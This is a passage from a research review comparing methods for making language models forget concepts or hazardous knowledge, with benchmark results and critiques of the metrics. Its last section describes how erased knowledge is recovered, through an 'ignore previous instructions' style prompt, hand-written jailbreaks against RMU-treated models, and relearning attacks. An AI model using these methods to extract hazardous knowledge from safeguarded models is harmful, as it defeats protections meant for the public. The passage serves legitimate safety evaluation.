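| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 79.2 | 10.8 | 56.0 |

Without EMBER, CRISP removed more of the target than RMU on Gemma, while RMU removed more on Llama when the questions were multiple-choice. Their effects on similar subjects differed by only a few points, so neither method was clearly more precise.

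Erasure looks much more complete on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, partly because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its multiple-choice accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. CRISP's 32.9% on Gemma then corresponds to a k of about 11%, and RMU's 43.4% to about 25%. Both estimates are still well above the methods' open-ended scores of 2.1% and 7.3%.

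Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the difference between recall and recognition. A model may no longer be able to produce "Hufflepuff" but still pick it from a list, because reading the word activates associations that the question alone doesn't.

The open-ended scores also reflect damage beyond the target. On Gemma, CRISP roughly halved open-ended accuracy on similar subjects, from 81.9% to 41.9%, while multiple-choice accuracy fell by only 18 points. The treated model had become worse at answering questions about the whole area. A near-zero open-ended score on the target is therefore weak evidence of precise erasure unless the score on similar subjects stays high.

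### What editing the embeddings adds

RMU and CRISP change the network's layers but not its embeddings. An embedding is the vector that represents a token before the first layer processes it. If the vector for "Hogwarts" already encodes an association with magic and boarding schools, the layers still receive that information, no matter how much training has changed them.

EMBER removes part of this vector. It takes the embeddings of all tokens in the forget and neutral sentences and approximates each as a sum of shared features:

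e(t) ≈ Σ Y(i,t) · z(i)

Here z(i) is a direction in embedding space, and Y(i,t) is token t's coefficient for that direction. Each feature keeps only the 1% of tokens with the largest coefficients. EMBER then selects features whose coefficients are much larger for tokens found only in the forget sentences than for tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model checks whether the selected features' tokens fit the concept.

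Suppose the vector for "Harry" is the sum of 2 times a first-name feature, 1 times a royalty feature, 3 times a wizarding feature, and a small remainder. EMBER subtracts 3δ times the wizarding feature and keeps the rest. A δ of 1 removes exactly the wizarding feature's estimated contribution, but larger values often worked better. For any one concept, EMBER edits at most 86 tokens in Gemma and 174 in Llama.

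The direction of the edit matters. On Llama, EMBER alone reduced multiple-choice accuracy on the targets from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise to the same embeddings reduced it only to 76.9%, and replacing them with the vocabulary's average embedding reduced it to 69.6%.

Adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP improved accuracy on similar subjects in every case, by up to 27 points on open-ended questions. It also lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the target, though hardly at all for RMU on Llama, and made the concept harder to relearn. But open-ended accuracy on the target rose by 4 to 8 points, so some of the gain on similar subjects came from forgetting less of the target. Suslik and colleagues suspect that methods that leave the embeddings unchanged compensate with aggressive changes elsewhere, so editing the embeddings may reduce the changes needed in other layers.

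EMBER's coverage is limited because its sentences come from English Wikipedia. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that editing English tokens would not suppress a concept when someone asks about it using tokens from another language.

### ELM against RMU

Gandikota and colleagues compared ELM with RMU and with RepNoise, a suppression method that combines gradient ascent with noise in the model's internal representations. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions, where guessing scores 25%, and a measure of fluency called reverse perplexity.

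| Model | Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 24.8 |
| | RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 25.0 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B | Original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 9.1 |
| | RMU | 49.4 | 37.0 | 4.1 |
| | RepNoise | 54.7 | 43.6 | 4.9 |
| | ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 4.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 3.6 |
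| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 3.0 |
| | RepNoise | 59.9 | 44.1 | 3.5 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 7.4 |

ELM and RMU removed about the same amount from Zephyr-7B, but ELM removed far more than RMU from both Llama models. ELM also brought biosecurity accuracy close to chance on much larger models, from 82.7% to 33.1% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 82.4% to 33.7% on Llama3-70B. There was no suppression baseline for these larger models.

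Gandikota and colleagues measured reverse perplexity by prompting each model about the erased subject and having a different language model score the resulting text. Lower values mean the text was easier for the second model to predict. They claim their method produces more fluent text than RMU and RepNoise, but their results clearly support this only on Zephyr-7B. RMU had the lowest value on both Llama models. The measure is also doubtful because repetitive text is easy to predict. On Llama3-8B, all three treated models scored better than the untouched original, and erasure is unlikely to have made them more fluent.

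Activation sizes may explain why Zephyr-7B writes badly after RMU. Both RMU and ELM produced unusual activation sizes in the early layers on forget text. These returned to normal by the middle layers with ELM but stayed disrupted through the last layer with RMU. Linear probes found little of the erased knowledge in either model at any layer.

To measure specificity, Gandikota and colleagues relied mainly on MMLU, the general exam. ELM lowered the three models' scores by 2 to 5 points, and RMU lowered them by 1 to 22. Most of the exam covers subjects far from the target. On the MMLU subjects closest to biosecurity and cybersecurity, both methods lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy slightly, ELM less than RMU. Gandikota and colleagues list damage to adjacent concepts among ELM's limitations.

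They also erased Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B Chat, using 3,000 excerpts from the novels. On the four-option questions that had exposed the *Who's Harry Potter* model's remaining knowledge, ELM lowered accuracy to 38.3% and RMU to 51.0%, both below that model's 58.6%. After the same correction for guessing, ELM's student could still answer about 18% of the questions, down from 55%. The treated models' text was about equally predictable, with reverse perplexities between 3.4 and 3.7. The test didn't include other fantasy novels, so it provides little evidence about specificity.

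RMU's poor result here may reflect its settings. Gandikota and colleagues tried many but note that a more thorough search may be necessary. In Suslik and colleagues' tests, RMU brought Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to chance level on average across 18 concepts, including Harry Potter. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and forget text were different. Still, ELM's lead on Harry Potter is weak evidence that self-distillation removes more of a concept than suppression does.

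### How many tokens to change

SHRED shows how precision depends on which tokens the teacher alters. Hu and colleagues varied P, the fraction of positions where the next token is removed from the teacher's predictions, from 10% to 100% on TOFU, testing several batch sizes and learning rates at each value.

At 10%, the student kept most of its other knowledge but forgot little of the target. At 100%, which is close to UNDIAL, it forgot the most of the target but also lost the most other knowledge. The best trade-offs came at 50% to 75%. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that UNDIAL worked better when they limited it to nouns and named entities.

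The retained-knowledge score in this sweep combines questions about the other invented authors, real authors and world facts. A separate breakdown of SHRED's results shows that the combined score rose despite damage to close neighbours. The average probability of correct answers fell from 0.99 to 0.74 for the other invented authors, but rose from 0.07 to 0.25 for real authors and from 0.02 to 0.11 for world facts. Hu and colleagues suggest that these increases occurred because memorising the invented authors had crowded out older knowledge. Gradient difference, which trains on a retain set, kept the average for the other invented authors at 0.89.

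### Facts that the forget text never states

SHRED did poorly at removing the knowledge tested by WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on them fell by only about 3 to 5 points unless the learning rate was high enough to ruin its MMLU accuracy as well. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the forget documents, because SHRED cannot remove an answer that never appears in them.

The researchers checked whether a long word from each question's correct answer appeared anywhere in those documents. One did for 92.9% of the biosecurity questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones. They then read five of the cybersecurity matches, and in one of them the document taught something relevant. Another match paired a question about return addresses in a computer's memory with a document about network addresses. From this they estimate that the documents could teach the material for 10%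 to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five examples are too few for such an estimate, but the gap between the two subjects is large enough to support the general point that the documents cover the cybersecurity questions less well.

The limit comes from how SHRED chooses tokens, not from self-distillation in general. On the same model, ELM reduced accuracy from 44.3% to 27.2% using 1,000 cybersecurity texts. ELM's teacher compares an expert with a novice at every token, so the student may learn to avoid expert-level writing on the whole subject, including facts missing from those texts.

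Hu and colleagues offer a less favourable explanation for large drops like this. One WMDP question requires predicting what a short C program prints, which a model has to work out by tracing the code rather than recalling a document. If the model fails this question after erasure, the failure counts as forgotten hazardous knowledge, even though the model has lost ordinary programming ability. Their argument is about RMU, but it could also apply to ELM, whose cybersecurity score on Zephyr-7B is almost identical. Checking this would require testing harmless programming questions of similar difficulty alongside the hazardous ones.

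Adding more documents to the forget set would not necessarily solve the coverage problem. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines forget sets that contain texts the model never memorised. Let M be the memorised part of a forget set F, U the unseen part, and g the gradient of the prediction loss on each part or on the retain set R. If a step of size η raises the loss on F, the loss on the retain set changes by approximately

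η · (|M|/|F|) · ⟨g_M, g_R⟩ + η · (|U|/|F|) · ⟨g_U, g_R⟩

The inner product ⟨·,·⟩ is large when two gradients point in similar directions. In the paper's experiments, it was much larger for the unseen texts. Those texts contain no memorised content to remove, so training against them mostly damages general language ability. A developer who added thousands of obscure fan stories to improve coverage of Harry Potter could make the erasure less specific without removing any more of the concept.

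### Harmless questions that contain target words

A neighbouring question may share only a word with the target. Peleg and colleagues asked models trained to forget the Challenger disaster which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear twice. The answer is L, but after training on the earlier data, the NPO model answered C and the RMU model repeated the word "Answer". Across similar questions, accuracy fell from 70% to 58% with NPO, 56% with RMU and 42% with gradient difference.

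Shankar and colleagues treat this kind of damage as a separate failure from incomplete forgetting and credit the finding to Dang and colleagues, whose paper *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model trained with RMU can learn to associate the random target vector with individual words, so one target word in a harmless question may produce that vector and spoil the answer.

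Dang and colleagues propose changing the retain loss by adding a small random vector δ, drawn from a normal distribution, to the original model's activations a₀(x). On retain text, the model is then trained to match a₀(x) + δ. This is meant to help it still answer correctly when a stray target word shifts its activations slightly.

An earlier experiment in *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, shows how severe the effect can be. The experiment tested an RMU-treated Zephyr-7B on harmless multiple-choice questions, with one wrong option in each replaced by a phrase from the forgotten subject. Accuracy fell nearly to chance, even though the correct option was unchanged. The drops were smaller in college chemistry and virology, and virology accuracy had been below chance even before the options were replaced.

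RMU seems unusually vulnerable. *BLUR* (2025) inserted forget-set text into MMLU questions and found that models treated with gradient ascent, NPO and other methods were relatively robust. The models did worse when one prompt combined a forget question with a retain question. On TOFU, the answers of a model treated with gradient ascent and a KL retain term had an overlap of 0.59 with the correct answers when retain questions were asked alone, but only 0.38 when the prompts were combined.

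Suslik and colleagues looked at the same problem one word at a time. After erasing Valentine's Day from Llama with EMBER and a related edit to the other layers, they asked the model about the scent of a rose and got a normal answer. When they asked it to define "romance", it described a genre, and when they asked for a "romantic" film, it repeated itself in a loop. Incoherent answers were most common for words that occur mainly in text about the erased concept. Gemma could still describe Prince Harry after Harry Potter was erased. The same pattern appeared with methods that don't edit the embeddings, so EMBER alone does not explain it.

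Self-distillation might cause less of this damage, since it trains towards a usable distribution instead of a random vector. It could also cause a different kind of damage if the student learns to refuse whenever a target word appears. None of these experiments on target words included a self-distillation method.

### Tests that include both families

RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, provides the best shared evidence on coverage because its questions take several forms. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama3-8B, the average score fell from 80.1 to 27.7 with SHRED, 35.0 with RMU and 50.6 with NPO. Gradient ascent and gradient difference lowered it below 10 but also destroyed much of the model's general ability. Hu and colleagues do not report results on RWKU's neighbouring facts.

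Pang and colleagues reported that on the RWKU benchmark, LEAF-OPD, a self-distillation method, left less than half as much of the target as NPO, a suppression method, and did slightly better on neighbouring facts. Some of that lead may come from refusals, which RWKU's scoring counts as forgetting.

The WMDP results favour self-distillation less consistently. ELM and RMU were nearly equal on Zephyr-7B, ELM was ahead on the Llama models, and SHRED barely worked on cybersecurity. Results therefore varied as much among self-distillation methods as between the two families.

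The two most detailed tests of precision cannot settle the comparison. Suslik and colleagues' main results on 18 concepts cover only suppression and direct edits to the weights, and Peleg and colleagues' results on indirect and reverse questions also leave out self-distillation. ELM has multiple-choice scores for Harry Potter, but no open-ended scores and none on other fantasy novels. Combining results across papers would not fill these gaps, because the papers use different forget and retain data. Changing that data changed gradient difference's accuracy on retained Challenger questions by 21 points.

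## Which approach keeps unrelated capability intact?

Researchers usually summarise retained capability in a composite score, and what that score includes affects which method looks best. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, the "model utility" score combines results on questions about the invented authors the model should still know, real authors and world facts. A model can therefore lose knowledge of the invented authors it should still know, improve on the other questions and show no overall loss.

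### Attention smoothing on TOFU

In Attention Smoothing Unlearning (ASU), the student imitates a copy of the model with flatter attention. Zare Zade and colleagues compared ASU with several other methods on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that had memorised all 200 TOFU authors. They used each method to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors, training for five passes through the data.

They calculated model utility from six measures on each of the three sets of questions:

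- word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one
- the probability of the correct answer
- how strongly the model prefers a paraphrase of the correct answer to false alternatives
- similarity in meaning to the original model's answer
- whether the answer implies the correct one, according to a separate language model
- token entropy, which is low when an answer keeps repeating the same words

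Forget efficacy applies all of these measures except similarity to questions about the authors the model is meant to forget. It reverses every measure except token entropy, so a model scores high only if its answers lack the correct facts and aren't repetitive.

Both scores are harmonic means, n / Σ(1/x), so low values reduce them more than they would reduce an ordinary average. For example, the harmonic mean of 90 and 10 is 18, while their ordinary average is 50, and a single value near zero brings the score close to zero.

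The table shows the results of forgetting 20 authors. In every run, the loss also included an ordinary training term for the retained authors. The fourth column gives forget efficacy, recalculated without token entropy from the paper's detailed results.

| Forget loss | Model utility | Forget efficacy | Forget efficacy without token entropy | Word overlap on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
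| Gradient ascent | 50.29 | 0.01 | 95.3 | 35.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 56.58 | 73.04 | 79.9 | 44.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 73.36 | 45.95 | 96.0 | 84.6 |
| ASU | 73.82 | 78.72 | 79.1 | 68.7 |

The original model had a utility of 75.85, so ASU lost about 2 points and NPO about 19. Gradient ascent scored only 0.01 on forget efficacy, even though its answers about the authors had almost no overlap with the correct ones, because they repeated the same words so much that token entropy fell to zero. Maximum entropy also scored badly for this reason. ASU's lead in forget efficacy therefore comes from its more fluent answers, since it forgot no more than NPO on the other four measures.

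ASU's advantage over NPO in utility is more reliable because it also appears in the answers about retained authors. ASU tied with maximum entropy in utility, but maximum entropy preserved much more knowledge of the retained authors. ASU made up the difference by giving higher probabilities to correct answers about real authors (53.6 against 47.0) and world facts (49.3 against 43.9).

ASU's lead over NPO also depends on the model. With a KL retain term, the gap was 16 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat but only 6 on Llama-3.1-8B. Zare Zade and colleagues tuned ASU's attention temperature for each task, while on TOFU they ran NPO and maximum entropy with the best settings from earlier papers. More tuning might have helped those two methods.

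On other benchmarks, suppression methods kept about as much capability as ASU. On the books task of MUSE, the benchmark of news and books, the original model scored 69.1 on knowledge it should keep. NPO scored 61.4, and ASU scored 58.9 or 62.5 depending on the retain term. But ASU removed more of the knowledge it was meant to remove. The score for that knowledge fell from 47.1 to 19.0 or 28.6 with ASU, and to about 37 with NPO.

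The comparison with representation misdirection (RMU) on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, was even closer. Zephyr-7B scored 58.5 on MMLU, the general exam, before erasure, 57.0 after RMU and 57.5 after ASU. Mistral-7B scored 59.0, 57.7 and 57.2, in the same order. For this test, Zare Zade and colleagues trained the student to match the smoothed teacher's activations at one layer and updated only three layers, much as RMU does. The results may be similar because both methods changed so little of the network.

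### SHRED without a retain set

SHRED, which removes the least predictable tokens of the forget text from the teacher's predictions, has to preserve capability without any retain text. Hu and colleagues compared it with other methods, most of which used a retain set. In the table below, "target" is how much of the unwanted material the model still produces or assigns high probability to, so lower is better. The other scores measure what the model should keep. The experiments used the eight-billion-parameter versions of Hubble, a set of language models that Wei and colleagues trained from scratch and released in 2025 to study memorisation.

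| Method | TOFU: target | TOFU: utility | MUSE books: target | MUSE books: retained | RWKU: target | RWKU: utility | Hubble facts: target | Hubble facts: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (no retain set) | 0.181 | 0.454 | 0.030 | 0.196 | 8.1 | 24.5 | 0.394 | 0.503 |
| Gradient difference | 0.000 | 0.625 | 0.219 | 0.372 | 9.2 | 28.0 | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| NPO | 0.294 | 0.557 | 0.250 | 0.446 | 50.6 | 60.5 | 0.964 | 0.503 |
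| SimNPO | 0.663 | 0.613 | 0.298 | 0.512 | 54.9 | 60.5 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| RMU | 0.823 | 0.608 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 35.0 | 46.5 | 0.850 | 0.509 |
| Cross-entropy unlearning | 0.002 | 0.636 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 26.5 | 58.2 | 0.430 | 0.501 |
| SHRED | 0.055 | 0.637 | 0.237 | 0.519 | 27.7 | 56.5 | 0.113 | 0.512 |

SHRED had the highest utility on TOFU and MUSE books, though only by 0.001 and 0.007. Its strength is that it did reasonably well on every benchmark, while methods that did well on one often failed on another. Cross-entropy unlearning, for example, erased all the knowledge the model was supposed to keep on MUSE books.

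On RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, that same method beat SHRED on both scores. NPO and SimNPO also kept more utility than SHRED, but left about twice as much of the target in the model. SHRED lost 7 points of the original model's 63.5 utility, and NPO lost 3. RWKU is the only one of these benchmarks that uses an ordinary instruction-tuned model without first training it to memorise the target, so these losses may better predict what a developer would see.

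The Hubble results barely distinguish the methods on general capability, because all the MMLU scores lie between 0.499 and 0.512. The methods differed greatly in how much of the factual text they made the model forget. The original model reproduced that text perfectly, and NPO barely changed this, while SHRED brought the score close to the 0.119 of an oracle trained without the text. On the literary passages, there was almost nothing to forget, because the original model scored only 0.197 and the oracle 0.169. Gradient ascent and SHRED had identical scores on those passages.

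On the MUSE news task, SHRED forgot almost exactly as much as the oracle but lost much more of the knowledge it should have kept. Its score for retained knowledge fell from 0.552 to 0.389, while the oracle scored 0.550.

SHRED's TOFU score also does not reveal its losses on retained authors, because gains on real authors and world facts offset them. The probability of correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74, and the word overlap of those answers fell from 0.98 to 0.79. Among the gains, the treated model named Khushwant Singh as the author of *Train to Pakistan*, a question that both the original and the retrained model got wrong.

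A developer couldn't expect these gains from a model that hasn't first memorised 200 invented authors. It is also unclear how much each change contributed to the average, because the composite must use values scaled differently from the six component scores that Hu and colleagues print. The harmonic mean of the printed scores for the original model would be about 0.09, but its reported utility is 0.63.

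### What the models say about the target

Zare Zade and colleagues show answers from models trained to forget 20 authors in the TOFU benchmark. One question is about an author the model should forget, and another is about one it should remember.

| Method | Author born in Astana on 7 February 1952 (forget) | Chukwu Akabueze's date of birth (keep) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Nikolai Abilov | 26 September 1965 |
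| Gradient ascent | The word "full", repeated | Part of the name, then "full", repeated |
| NPO | Yevgeny Grishin, with further invented details | The correct date, then invented details |
| Preference training towards refusals | A refusal | A refusal |
| Maximum entropy | Nikolai Abkov | The correct date |
| ASU | Yevgeny Grinch | The correct date |

ASU produced the most useful pair of answers, though single examples can mislead. Maximum entropy produced a fluent answer to the first question, but its average token entropy on forgotten authors was only 15 out of 100, compared with 79 for ASU. "Abkov" is also so close to "Abilov" that the model probably still retains the name.

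Hu and colleagues got the same kinds of answer when they asked for the birth date of Rajeev Majumdar, an invented author. The model trained with gradient difference repeated a Cyrillic token about 60 times, and the model trained towards refusals refused. The model trained with SHRED gave a wrong date and called him "The celebrated Author", even though the question had included his name.

Refusals can damage unrelated capability when they spread to other questions. After preference training to forget 20 authors, one model also refused nearly all questions about retained and real authors, and its utility fell to zero. Zare Zade and colleagues reached a utility of 74.24, slightly above ASU's, by combining refusal training with a retain loss that makes refusals less likely than the original answers on retained questions. LEAF-OPD's student also learns to refuse, and its score for other knowledge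 stayed at or above the original level.

### Is a confident falsehood an acceptable cost?

Hu and colleagues treat SHRED's wrong answers as a success because a model retrained without the data also produces made-up answers. Zare Zade and colleagues add that gibberish is a security risk because it reveals that something was erased and might help an attacker recover it. A refusal can also reveal the erasure, whereas a fluent wrong answer looks like any other mistake.

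A fluent falsehood is also harder for an honest user to detect. In TOFU the mistake is harmless because Nikolai Abilov is fictional, but Yuan and colleagues' objection to invented facts applies when the target is a real person. In hazardous biology, a wrong protocol might hinder an attacker, but it could also endanger a student asking a legitimate question about laboratory safety. Forget efficacy doesn't measure these differences, since a fluent error scores well as long as it doesn't reveal the fact.

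The problem also appeared when Zare Zade and colleagues erased knowledge of real people, rather than invented authors, from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before erasure, about 68% of the model's answers about these people implied the correct answer. After ASU with a KL retain term, about 5% did, although the answers were no more repetitive than before. The researchers do not report how many of the other answers were false and how many were vague.

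For question answering, at least, a developer can preserve capability without accepting false answers. When Zare Zade and colleagues combined ASU with their more successful form of refusal training, utility on the 20-author task rose from 73.82 to 75.60 and forget efficacy from 78.72 to 86.94. This is a good reason to prefer refusals when the target is a real person. However, the combination relies on having questions for the model to refuse, so it doesn't apply directly to text that a model continues, such as a news article or a chapter of a novel.

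### Long training and successive requests

SHRED stays stable under long training partly because the teacher is unchanged at some positions. When Hu and colleagues removed the next token at every position, leaving none unchanged, utility drifted further.

Batch size and the use of low-rank adapters also affected utility. Small batches preserved utility better than large ones, even when each step used a single example. Hu and colleagues suggest that averaging over many examples cancels out what is specific to each and leaves an update to features that the examples share, which other knowledge may need too. They don't test this directly. With low-rank adapters instead of full-weight training, forgetting proceeded similarly, but utility settled about 8 points lower on a 100-point scale. This could matter for other self-distillation methods that use adapters, such as ELM, although ELM also has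 a retain term.

Companies may receive erasure requests over several years, so small losses can add up. Hu and colleagues simulated this on TOFU by having the model forget 2 authors, then 10, then 20, with each set including the previous one. Over the three rounds, SHRED's utility fell by about 0.08, compared with about 0.15 for NPO and RMU. After each round, the researchers tested all the authors the model should have forgotten by then, which would have shown whether it had regained knowledge of earlier ones.

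Zare Zade and colleagues ran longer sequences of erasure requests, each for a new group of authors. A sequence had ten requests of 2 authors, ten of 10 authors, or nine of 20 authors, and the sequence of nine covered 90% of the benchmark by the end. All the methods used a retain loss, but the set of authors to keep shrank with each request.

Gradient ascent collapsed immediately. NPO started fairly well and then deteriorated on the sequences with 10 or 20 authors per request. With 20 authors per request, the average of ASU's utility and forget efficacy stayed close to 75, compared with about 70 for maximum entropy. The two methods kept similar utility, so the gap came from forget efficacy, which penalises repetitive answers.

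In these sequences, Zare Zade and colleagues measured forgetting only on the authors in the latest request. Their score would therefore not drop if a model began to remember the first group again while forgetting the ninth. SHRED's test avoids this gap.

### Independent rankings

The people who designed ASU and SHRED also ran the comparisons above. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) is a useful check because its team had no part in designing UNDIAL, the self-distillation method in their test. Some of them did design AltPO, a competing method that trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers it has generated itself. The team built a shared software framework, which Hu and colleagues later used to run their baselines, and tested eight methods on a one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model. Each method had 27 tuning runs on the task of forgetting 20 TOFU authors.

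The methods received scores for forgetting, utility and privacy. The privacy score comes from four tests of whether a text was in the training data. It is high when the treated model's results on these tests are close to those of a model retrained without the data on the forgotten authors. Utility combines TOFU's usual score with the fluency of answers about forgotten authors, relative to the original model. The table leaves out two methods that train the model to say it doesn't know.

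| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined score | Combined without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the authors | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
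| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

UNDIAL came third of eight with privacy in the combined score and seventh without it. Gradient difference moved from last place to first. The score without privacy rewards a method for forgetting more than a retrained model would: by that formula, the retrained model scores only 0.47. (The paper prints 0.58 for it in both rankings, apparently by mistake.)

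The utility scores are stronger evidence against self-distillation, because they don't depend on how the scores are combined. UNDIAL kept 78% of the original utility, while NPO and SimNPO kept nearly all of it. Only RMU kept less than UNDIAL. One possible reason is the range of settings Dorna and colleagues tried for UNDIAL. The learning rates went up to six times the highest they tried for the other methods, and the penalties went as high as those that had made a small model write poorly in UNDIAL's original experiments. They don't report which settings they finally chose.

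Tuning affects how the methods rank because each can produce models ranging from barely changed to badly damaged, and the experimenter compares only one from each method. Dorna and colleagues chose the run with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out of this choice because measuring it requires a retrained model for comparison, which a developer would rarely have.

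Suppose a milder NPO run had scored 0.32 for forgetting, 0.99 for utility and 0.60 for privacy. Its harmonic mean without privacy would be 0.48, so the selection rule would still choose the actual run, which scored 0.69. But with privacy included, the milder run would score 0.52, level with RMU, compared with 0.15 for the actual run. The choice of run alone could therefore move NPO from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

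NPO kept 99% of the original utility in Dorna and colleagues' test but only about 88% in Hu and colleagues' TOFU comparison, although both used the same framework. Different tuning is a likely cause of the gap, but the two utility scores also differ slightly in what they include.

Giving every method the same number of runs doesn't fully solve this problem. In one test, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) allows nine runs per method. These cover nine learning rates for gradient ascent but only three for UNDIAL, each tried at three penalty strengths.

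UNDIAL seems easier to stabilise than gradient difference. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* reports that UNDIAL "barely needs retaining", and its experiments use no retain loss with it. Gradient difference needed careful tuning, with a forget-loss weight of 0.01 on MUSE books and 1 on MUSE news.

That contrast comes from the notes on settings in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), so it is evidence about ease of tuning, not about how much capability UNDIAL preserves.

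### Costs of self-distillation

The clearest sign of hidden damage to unrelated capability comes from the experiment that erased knowledge of real people. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Neighbour utility covers questions about comparable people, which the model should still answer correctly, and GSM8K tests arithmetic word problems.

| Method | Neighbour utility | Forget efficacy | MMLU | GSM8K |
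|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.4 | 36.8 | 63.8 | 75.5 |
| NPO | 21.4 | 71.4 | 53.5 | 69.3 |
| Maximum entropy | 48.0 | 48.1 | 62.5 | 69.5 |
| Refusal training that preserves other answers | 52.8 | 78.0 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| ASU, ordinary retain training | 54.1 | 77.0 | 63.4 | 63.9 |
| ASU, KL retain term | 55.8 | 79.6 | 62.9 | 68.8 |

ASU preserved knowledge of comparable people and performance on MMLU very well, but it lost 7 to 12 points on arithmetic, while NPO, which did far more damage elsewhere, lost only 6. Zare Zade and colleagues do not explain the drop. To solve a word problem, a model must pick out particular numbers from the question, and a student trained to imitate flatter attention might do this less well. If so, the drop comes from ASU's teacher and not from self-distillation in general. Testing UNDIAL or SHRED on the same arithmetic problems would help to show whether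 that is the cause.

Self-distillation might also make a model's output less varied. ASU's token entropy on questions about the erased people fell from 89.6 to 73.8 with ordinary retain training, but rose slightly to 91.4 with the KL term. The retain loss therefore seems to affect token entropy more than the distillation does. But token entropy measures only repetition within an answer, so a model could give the same fluent answer every time and still score well. Neither the ASU nor the SHRED experiments measure how much a model's answers to the same question vary.

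Hu and colleagues measured drift over repeated rounds of erasure and found that SHRED's utility fell with successive requests. This is probably because each round takes its teacher from the model left by the previous one. Training on the unchanged positions then preserves that model's behaviour, including any damage, and nothing pulls the student back towards the original model. Using the original model as the teacher for those positions would be a simple way to test this.

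The evidence for self-distillation is more favourable in other kinds of training. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues in which self-distillation let a model learn new tasks without losing its general abilities. That result may not carry over to erasure, where the teacher's predictions are deliberately wrong at some positions.

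## Does the erased concept return under prompting or further training?

Suppression methods and the usual form of self-distillation both modify the original weights, so the treated model starts with everything that encoded the concept. Someone who wants to recover the concept can try different prompts, which requires only the ability to send the model text, or train the model further, which usually requires a copy of its weights. A developer who publishes the weights has to expect both kinds of attempt.

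### Different prompts

DUET trains a student to match the first token of an instructed teacher's answer. Zhong and colleagues asked both models 500 questions about Harry Potter, with and without an added prompt telling the model to ignore previous instructions. The table shows how much the answers overlapped with the correct ones, where 100 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Ordinary questions | With the countermanding prompt |
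|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| Original model with the instruction (the teacher) | 4.5 | 37.6 |
| DUET's student | 6.0 | 7.3 |

The countermanding prompt restored about 93% of the overlap that the instruction had removed from the teacher, but only about 4% of what DUET had removed from the student. But the student never received an instruction, so the prompt had nothing to cancel. A prompt designed to bypass the refusal would be a harder test. The comparison also didn't include a suppression method.

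Zhong and colleagues did include suppression methods when they tested the models on a different task. DUET trains on questions, so they gave the models 100 Harry Potter passages to continue. The original model's continuations had an overlap of 26.5 with the correct text. DUET's student scored 7.1 and a model treated with negative preference optimisation (NPO) scored 4.8, so the new format did not bring the concept back in either model. Both also got worse at continuing passages on general subjects. The original model scored 65.8 on these, DUET's student 55.3 and the NPO model 50.2. On the Harry Potter passages, SimNPO scored 31.3 and ordinary fine-tuning on refusals scored 35.7, both higher than the original model.

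Other prompts have been more successful. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes earlier work in which changing the question format was enough to recover facts from the *Who's Harry Potter* model. In another case, hand-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) recovered harmful information from models treated with representation misdirection (RMU). These models had resisted many automated attacks, and linear probes had found little of that information in them. Deeb and Roger explain that a probe can detect only information present in the activations, while the weights may hold knowledge that the model doesn't activate on that input.

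Further training is a more general test than a list of prompts because it doesn't require the tester to guess which wording will work.

### How a relearning test works

A relearning test, which briefly fine-tunes the treated model on related text, can mislead if the tester then asks about facts stated in that text. For example, if the text says that Harry's owl is called Hedwig and the tester asks for the owl's name, a correct answer does not show that the model retained the fact after erasure, because the fine-tuning may have taught it.

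Deeb and Roger solve this problem by training on some facts and testing on others. The developer erases a set of facts. The tester splits the set at random into a training part, T, and a test part, V, then fine-tunes the model on T and asks only about V. If the facts are independent, nothing in T reveals the answers in V, so any answers that come back must still have been in the weights after the erasure.

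Training on some of the erased facts (T) can expose others (V) because the same erasure hid both. For example, a student that has learned to refuse every question about Harry Potter may start answering again after it is trained to answer a few of them. If the owl's name is still stored in its weights, the student can then give it, even though the training text never mentioned an owl.

The formal standard behind the test is

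I(U(θ); Y) = 0

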